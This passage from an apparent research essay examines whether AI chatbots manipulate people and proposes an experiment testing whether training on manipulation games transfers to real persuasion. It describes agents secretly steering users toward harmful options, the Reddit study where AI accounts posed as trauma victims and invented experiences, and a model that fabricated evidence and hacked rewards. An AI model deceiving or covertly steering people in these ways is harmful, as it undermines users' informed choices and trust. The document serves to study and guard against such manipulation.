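The offer also shows that many people cared little about their choice. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar. Most of them would presumably not have bought the book with their own money. If 35% of people keep their book whether or not it is sponsored, persuasion raises the share of all participants who choose and keep a sponsored book from about 8% to about 21%. This would still be a large gain for a seller, but it is much smaller than the rise from 22.4% to 61.2% in the share who choose one.

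In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants made hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. After talking to an agent that secretly favoured a harmful option, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of the emotional cases, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral assistant. In the financial cases, the rate was about 62%, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures).

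Giving the agent a list of established psychological tactics did not significantly raise these rates. The hidden goal alone was enough, and this was mostly true in DeepMind's policy conversations too.

In the financial cases, people switched to the best option 31.7% of the time after talking to the neutral assistant, but only 5.3% after talking to the manipulative one. The neutral assistant was meant to help, so this gap combines the harm from manipulation with the benefit of good advice that the manipulated group didn't get. A group that talked to no one would have separated the two effects. The decisions were also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake.

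In both studies, AI systems manipulated people after researchers told the systems to promote particular options. The studies are evidence of what a company could do with a chatbot, not of what a chatbot learns to do through practice.

### The price of a conversation

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI systems can persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will make as much difference as some claim. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

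In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for a typical ten-minute conversation. The AI raised 21 pence more than a conversation about nothing in particular, so no charity could raise money that way. AppcoUK, which had to find people willing to listen unpaid, collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of reaching people in their estimates for political campaigns. Simon reports that they put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. A million dollars would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. This advantage is modest given how little it costs to generate a chatbot's replies. Much of the remaining money is presumably spent on getting people's attention.

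Even a persuasive chatbot may change few votes if few people talk to it. Suppose a campaign texts a million American voters and 1% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot. If one in 25 of those 10,000 switches sides, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the campaign gains 400 voters. If these switches fade as fast as opinions did, about 130 remain after a month. That could decide a very close local election but would make no difference in most other elections.

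Each conversation in the experiments presented one side, but in a real campaign a voter may hear from both parties' chatbots in the same week. The effects might then largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

Distrust is another possible obstacle, though the evidence is mixed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports this effect in conversations where ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions.

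The model in that study was instructed not to deceive anyone, so even honest arguments seem to become less persuasive when people think the speaker is partisan. But knowing that the speaker is an AI may matter much less. The voters in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

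### Would anyone notice?

None of these experiments documents an election or market that chatbots have visibly changed, though we might expect such changes if chatbots are so persuasive. Effects often shrink outside studies, as they did for nudges, and the lack of visible influence could mean that the effects of AI persuasion shrink too.

It could also mean that few people have used it yet. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 23% of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025, but they describe the major companies as still experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots. In politics, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. Their sources include a July 2026 NPR story, a case study by the company Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and an Anthropic report on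 the misuse of its models.

To show that a chatbot changed votes, and not only that a campaign used it, researchers need a comparable group of voters whom the campaign left alone. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments with human campaigners that included such groups. In some, long conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes, and in others, text messages affected what voters did. Conversation and text can therefore both influence people outside paid surveys, but these experiments don't show how well an AI would do in place of the human campaigners.

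Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people in each of two groups, where p is the share who would vote for the candidate anyway and d is the change in that share. If p is 50%, detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 40,000 people per group. Without a trial, a shift of that size would disappear among all the other reasons why votes change. The people affected may not notice either. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of those whose chatbot openly promoted sponsored books reported any bias.

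By the same formula, however, detecting a ten-point change takes only 400 people per group, and opinion polls would probably pick up a change that large if it spread through a whole electorate. The lack of visible effects is therefore reasonable evidence against large, widespread influence so far, but very weak evidence against small effects or large effects on a few people.

### Where did the skill come from?

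Even if AI systems were as persuasive in real campaigns as in experiments, this would not show that they had learned to persuade in simple tasks. The language models in these studies could have learned this from human writing or from their developers' later training, and the researchers gave them a goal and often a strategy. Nobody compared a model that had practised on a game with an otherwise identical copy that had not.

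Developers' training can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believed to be the same size. The March 2025 version moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and a smaller share of its claims was accurate. The researchers could not see how OpenAI had trained either version. Practice on simple tasks, training to please users, or training to write longer answers might have contributed to the difference.

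These experiments isolate the effect of only one kind of training, which used political conversations to make models more persuasive in such conversations. It added 2.3 points for the open-source models and about 0.6 for the commercial ones. If training on 56,283 conversations from the target task adds so little to a strong model, practice on a two-button game would probably add even less. But this training was used only to choose the best of a dozen drafts, a mild form of optimisation that leaves the persuader's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which changes those weights, might add more.

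## What experiment would settle the question?

An experiment could compare a language model that has practised on manipulation games with an otherwise identical copy that hasn't. This could test two of the five things that might carry over from a game, skill at influence and the disposition to manipulate. The experiment would need a model whose weights researchers can change, several comparison groups, and a series of tests that gradually become more like real life.

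### A choice between three savings accounts

Suppose participants earn £5 by doing a dull task, then put the money into one of three invented savings accounts. The accounts differ in their fees, their risk and how long they take to pay out. Participants earn the money first so that they treat it as their own.

For each participant, software picks one account at random as the target, and the persuader is told to get the participant to choose it. Without a persuader, a third of people would choose the target by chance, however popular each account is. The software also randomly assigns each participant to one of five groups, or arms, without telling them which.

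In one arm, participants talk to an assistant about something unrelated before they choose. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar conversation as their control. This arm shows how people choose when nobody is trying to influence them, so the researchers can tell whether the other models persuade anyone at all.

Another group talks to the base model, which has had no extra training. Language models can already persuade people, so the games can account only for how much more persuasive the game-trained model is than the base model.

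Another copy of the model trains for the same time with the same algorithm, but on games that don't reward influencing anyone, such as mazes and word puzzles. This copy serves as a control because reinforcement learning on any task may change how a model writes. For example, if training on puzzles makes its replies longer, the model may include more facts and persuade more people without having learned anything about influence. Some of the control games should involve talking to a partner, so that researchers don't mistake the effects of practicing conversation for those of practicing manipulation.

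The copy of most interest trains on manipulation games, such as Werewolf, the courtroom game, and text versions of the two-square and investment games.

The last copy of the model trains on conversations about the savings accounts themselves, which shows how much it can gain from direct practice. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar for politics, collecting the training conversations in one study and testing the results in another.

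Direct practice doesn't always help, though. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum site Reddit to people who had invited arguments against their opinions. A model fine-tuned on replies that had changed minds in the past succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 17% for models without this training. But the fine-tuned model was a version of GPT-4o, while the others were a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, so the training may not fully explain the gap. In the savings experiment, every arm with a persuader would therefore start from the same model and use the same instructions.

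Comparing stages of training in this way is practical. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) has already studied how training affects a model's persuasiveness, using participants recruited online.

### From the game to daily life

The researchers would run five tests, each with a little more of what makes real decisions different from games.

| Test | What participants do | Reason for including it |
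|---|---|---|
| New players | Play the games used in training | Shows whether tactics learned against simulated players work on people |
| New rules | Play altered versions, for example with three squares or with all rewards visible | Separates a flexible skill from a memorised routine |
| Written choice | Read one message from the model, then choose an account | Adds language and money, but gives the model no chance to adapt |
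| Open conversation | Talk to the model, look things up, and choose or leave | Adds replies, rival information and the freedom to walk away |
| Field setting | Use a shopping assistant at home for a month | Adds habits, distractions, other people and time |

The point at which an effect disappears suggests what removed it. If the game-trained model persuades people with a single written message but not in open conversation, people may be checking its claims during the conversation. The researchers could test this by giving only half the participants a search page.

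If the model can't steer people even in the games it trained on, it has no skill to transfer, and the researchers should fix the training before going further. Otherwise, they should run all the remaining tests, even if the effect disappears partway through, because it could still appear in a later test. For example, the reasoning model o3 persuaded people well even though it failed against a program that punished it for saying too much.

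The results have to count everyone who starts a conversation, including those who walk out. Suppose a pushy model talks to 100 people, 20 leave in annoyance, and 40 of the other 80 choose the target. Its success rate is 40%, but it would look like 50% if the researchers excluded the people who left. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a British study that randomised 8,412 people in its first experiment, checked for this problem and found no evidence that dropout differed between models or strategies.

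The Reddit experiment is harder to interpret on this point. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded 583 of them because they were later deleted. If the replies affected which posts were deleted, the success rates could be biased.

### The transfer ratio

To compare practice on games with practice on the real task, the researchers can calculate

transfer ratio = (G − B) / (T − B),

where G, B and T are the shares of people who choose the target after talking to the game-trained model, the base model and the target-trained model.

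Suppose 33% of people choose the target without a persuader, 38% with the base model, 40% with the game-trained model and 46% with the target-trained model. The ratio is (40 − 38) / (46 − 38), or 0.25, which means that practice on games produced a quarter of the improvement that direct practice did. A ratio of 0 would mean that the games added nothing, and a ratio of 1 would mean that they helped as much as direct practice.

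Researchers should report the differences in percentage points as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone can mislead. It would also be 0.25 if the gains were 0.2 and 0.8 points, which few people would care about. If direct practice doesn't help, as may have happened on Reddit, the denominator is close to zero or negative and the ratio is meaningless.

A slightly more exact version of the formula for election trials gives the numbers below, for an 80% chance of detecting each difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

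| Shares to tell apart | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70%, as in the two-square game | About 90 |
| 38% and 46%, base against target-trained | About 600 |
| 38% and 40%, base against game-trained | About 9,300 |
| 39% and 40% | About 37,500 |

The last row matters if the model trained on unrelated games reaches 39%. Half of the gain in the model trained on manipulation games would then come from training in general, and the researchers would need about four times as many people to detect the half that came from the manipulation games themselves.

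Most persuasion studies are too small to detect a difference like the one between 38% and 40%. That is a d of about 0.04, the same as the average effect of a nudge after correction for publication bias. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) planned for 1,050 participants, including 300 human persuaders, to have a 90% chance of detecting a much larger effect, d = 0.27.

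The ratio is even harder to estimate precisely. With 9,300 people in each arm, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.41. With 600, it would run from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the study could not show whether practice on simple tasks was useless or nearly as effective as practice at real persuasion.

Five arms of 9,300 people each would require 46,500 participants. Paying each participant £5 for the dull task and £2 for a ten-minute conversation would cost about £325,000 for one setting. A large AI company could afford that, but few university departments could.

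### Why more participants are not enough

If a school tests a new teaching method with one teacher and the old method with another, adding pupils won't show whether the method or the teacher made the difference. Training runs pose the same problem. Reinforcement learning involves chance, so two copies of a model can learn different habits from the same training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, the model learned to hack its rewards in some runs and never did in others.

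Suppose the persuasion rates of models from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With only one run per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of at least √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, no matter how many people are recruited. That is larger than the two-point effect in the example.

With k runs and n people in each arm, the squared standard error is

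2σ²/k + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose the target in the two arms. Sixteen runs and 9,300 people per arm would give only about a 50% chance of detecting the two-point effect. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 32 runs and 18,600 people. Nobody knows the true variation between runs, so a pilot study would have to estimate it first.

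The experiment needs several source tasks for a similar reason. A model trained only on Werewolf might become more persuasive because that game rewards confident accusations, which would be weak evidence that manipulation games in general have this effect. The choice of target setting matters just as much, because Akbulut and colleagues' results varied so much between domains and Zaman and colleagues' results varied so much between tasks.

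A reasonable plan would use four source games, with eight training runs on each, and four target settings, such as choosing a savings account, a charity, a phone contract and a sleep app. The researchers could follow Zaman and colleagues by holding back one setting and publishing their prediction for it before collecting any data. Four games would still be a small sample of the possible games. If three helped and one did harm, their average effect would be a poor predictor of a fifth game's effect.

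### Was it manipulation?

If the game-trained model does persuade more people, it might simply have learned to explain the accounts more clearly.

An experiment could offer people two accounts with the same risk and waiting time, but make one strictly worse by giving it a higher fee, so that no true and relevant fact favours it. If the game-trained model gets more people to choose the worse account than the base model does, the cause is probably deception, pressure or distraction, although a few people may choose it as a favour to the persuader.

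For the other accounts, participants can say beforehand how much they care about fees, risk and waiting, and the researchers can work out which account suits each person best. People may have good reasons to change their priorities during a conversation, so the researchers should ask again afterwards. Someone who chose the most expensive account has acted against their own preferences if they still care most about low fees, but they may have been persuaded by a good argument if they now care more about risk.

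A quiz on the accounts can detect false beliefs. If people who talked to the game-trained model are more likely to believe that the target has no fee, the model has probably misled them. The researchers could also test each model again with an instruction to be truthful. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) repeated an experiment with only that instruction added. If the game-trained model loses its lead, the lead probably depended on false claims. The researchers would still have to check each claim against the facts, because the prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained invented evidence even after being told to be honest.

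The researchers can also look for regret by revealing the persuader's hidden goal, correcting any false claims and letting everyone switch accounts for free, as Salvi and colleagues did with books. People in the no-persuader arm should get the same offer, since some would switch anyway. A much higher switching rate in the persuader arm would suggest that people feel the influence was unfair. But some people may be annoyed by the hidden goal and still like their choice, and others may feel no regret because they don't believe the correction.

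A follow-up a month later would show whether people still stand by their choice after living with it. But researchers also have a duty to correct false beliefs quickly. In the conspiracy study, everyone exposed to potentially false claims completed a corrective debriefing before leaving. If the savings experiment does the same, the follow-up can measure only the influence that survives correction. The researchers could delay the debriefing for people who heard only true claims, but those people are the least likely to have been deceived.

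### Who and what would the result apply to?

Under a framework from political science, researchers compare an experiment's people, treatments, outcomes and contexts separately with those of a particular target, so they must first decide what they want to predict. For example, they might want to know whether training a bank's chatbot on negotiation games would make it steer British pensioners towards expensive investments.

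The participants might be younger and more used to computers than pensioners. If enough older people take part, the researchers can correct for this by giving older participants' results more weight. This works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both who takes part and how easily people are persuaded. They can't correct for loneliness, for example, if they didn't ask about it.

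The treatment might differ from the one in the experiment because the bank uses a larger model or trains it for longer. The outcome would differ too, since choosing where to put £5 is not the same as choosing where to put a pension. Statistical adjustment can do little about either problem after the experiment, so the researchers should make the treatment and outcome as realistic as they can from the start.

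The context includes advertising, regulation and whether people can ask a financial adviser. An experiment in which nobody has an adviser can't measure the difference one would make. Giving a random half of the participants access to an adviser would let researchers estimate that effect and apply it to a population where advisers are more or less common.

With so many differences, the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. The framework includes a test for direction that combines results from deliberately varied settings. The researchers sort the one-sided p-values from K settings, starting with the smallest. To test whether the effect is positive in at least r of them, they take the r-th p-value and calculate

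p = (K − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎.

Suppose the four settings give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.015 and 0.20. The combined p-value for an effect in at least three settings is 2 × 0.015 = 0.03, which is significant at the 5% level. For an effect in all four, it is 0.20, which is not significant. The researchers could conclude that game training makes the model more persuasive in at least three of the settings, but not that it does so in all four.

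### What went wrong on Reddit

The most realistic test would study people who don't know they are in an experiment. The University of Zurich team did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind.

The accounts didn't disclose that they were AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In one condition, before an account replied to someone, another model guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

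The AI's replies succeeded 17% of the time without this profile and 18% with it, compared with 3% for replies from people. But the researchers randomly assigned posts only to the three AI conditions. Human users chose which posts to answer, and the AI system posted the best of 16 drafts, so the gap doesn't measure how much better an AI is than a person at the same task.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of deceiving people about who was making them. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. In 64.7% of them, the account appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have. In 42.9%, it claimed an identity, such as being a lawyer or a veteran.

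The team told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The researchers said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university at first defended the work, saying it had yielded important insights at minimal risk, though it formally warned the principal investigator. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The bioethicist Samia Hurst said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people have to be told about potential risks "even if those risks are low".

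Ethics review did not prevent this. The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee's assessments are recommendations that are not legally binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed some of them. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to contact online communities before studies begin. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

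In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare such experiments with medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They list the conditions under which American rules let researchers skip informed consent: the risk must be minimal, participants' rights and welfare must not suffer, the study must be impracticable with consent, and participants should learn the relevant facts afterwards where appropriate. These rules did not bind a Swiss university, but they are a useful checklist.

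On that checklist, the strongest argument for the Reddit study is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The claim that the risk was minimal is the weakest, because the accounts profiled people and invented traumas. The study could also harm people who never interacted with an AI account. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

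### A safer version

Researchers can hide some facts from people who have agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent but did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Researchers in the conspiracy study warned participants that some of what they read might be inaccurate. Those running the savings experiment could do both, and tell participants that they would learn its full purpose at the end.

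Invented options keep the lasting harm small because participants can't put their real pensions into them. But Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities in their policy experiment, so they had to stop participants from leaving the browser window to look them up. This removed one of the main protections people have in real life. A better solution would be to give participants a small set of searchable web pages about the invented accounts, including critical reviews and a rival adviser.

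At the end, every participant should receive the payout of the best account, whichever one they chose. They shouldn't know this in advance, because then their choice would have no stakes. They should also be able to leave at any point without losing their pay, which makes the experiment both more realistic and more ethical.

Debriefing should include a check that it worked. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz. Anyone who still believes a false claim after the quiz should see the correction again.

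A model trained to manipulate could do harm outside the experiment if somebody copied it. The researchers should therefore keep its weights secure and publish their methods and results without releasing the model.

In the field setting, volunteers could agree to use a shopping assistant for a month, knowing that it may sometimes promote particular products for research. It would promote only ordinary goods of similar quality, and the researchers would offer a full refund at the end. Knowing about the promotion may make volunteers more suspicious than ordinary customers, so the effect could be smaller. The researchers could check whether the effect grows over the month, as it should if suspicion fades.

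### How large an effect would matter?

Google DeepMind has not put a number on its threshold for dangerous manipulation. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework for managing severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, the company still described the level as exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026).

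Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the category. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, dates this version to 17 April 2026. In *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, Rijo (2026) reports stronger security for three kinds of capability, apparently including manipulation. The new early-warning levels he describes are for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

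European law also uses harm as a criterion. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Jaidka and Ahmed note that the Act also covers purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and impair informed decisions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

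No ethical experiment could show directly that a model crosses the legal line, because the experiment would have to cause significant harm. The savings experiment could show that a model uses manipulative techniques and that these change people's choices. We would still have to infer from its small stakes whether the same techniques would cause significant harm in a real pension decision.

The importance of a two-percentage-point effect depends on how many people it reaches and how much each of them loses. It would change 200,000 decisions among ten million shoppers. If each decision cost £5, shoppers would lose a total of £1 million, but nobody would suffer much. The same effect would change only 200 decisions among 10,000 people deciding whether to move their pensions, but each could cost someone years of income. The pension case fits the idea of significant harm to a person much better.

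These thresholds concern a model's total influence, wherever it came from. In the invented example, the game-trained model raises the share of choices that go to the target from 33% to 40%, but training on games accounts for only two of those seven percentage points. A regulator would care about the full seven-point increase. The transfer ratio matters more to a developer deciding whether training on games calls for extra safety tests.

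Before they see any results, the researchers should choose the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, they could later call any small effect important or negligible. If they choose two points, ruling out an effect that small takes about as many people as detecting it, so a small study that finds nothing would not show that manipulation fails to transfer.

### What each result would show

| Possible result | What it would show |
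|---|---|
| The game-trained model persuades more people than the base and unrelated-games models in every test, and more of them hold false beliefs or choose the strictly worse account | Skill at manipulation carries over from simple games to realistic persuasion |
| The same lead, but people understand the accounts and don't choose the worse one more often | The games taught persuasion, with little sign of manipulation |
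| The game-trained and unrelated-games models beat the base model by the same amount | Training in general made the model more persuasive, and manipulation games added nothing |
| The game-trained model leads with new players and new rules, but not in writing or conversation | It learned a skill that works only in games |
| It leads in open conversation but not in the field | Habits, other people or suspicion may cancel the effect |
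| It makes more false claims but persuades no more people | The disposition to manipulate carried over, but the skill did not |
| Only the target-trained model beats the base model, and the confidence interval rules out a two-point gain from games | The model can learn to persuade in this setting, but practice on games doesn't help enough to matter |
| No trained model beats the base model | Either the training failed or the base model had little room to improve, and the transfer ratio has no useful meaning |
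| Some games or training runs produce a large effect and others none | Transfer depends on what the model happens to learn, so developers would have to test each trained model |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and effects large enough to matter | The experiment was too small to answer the question |
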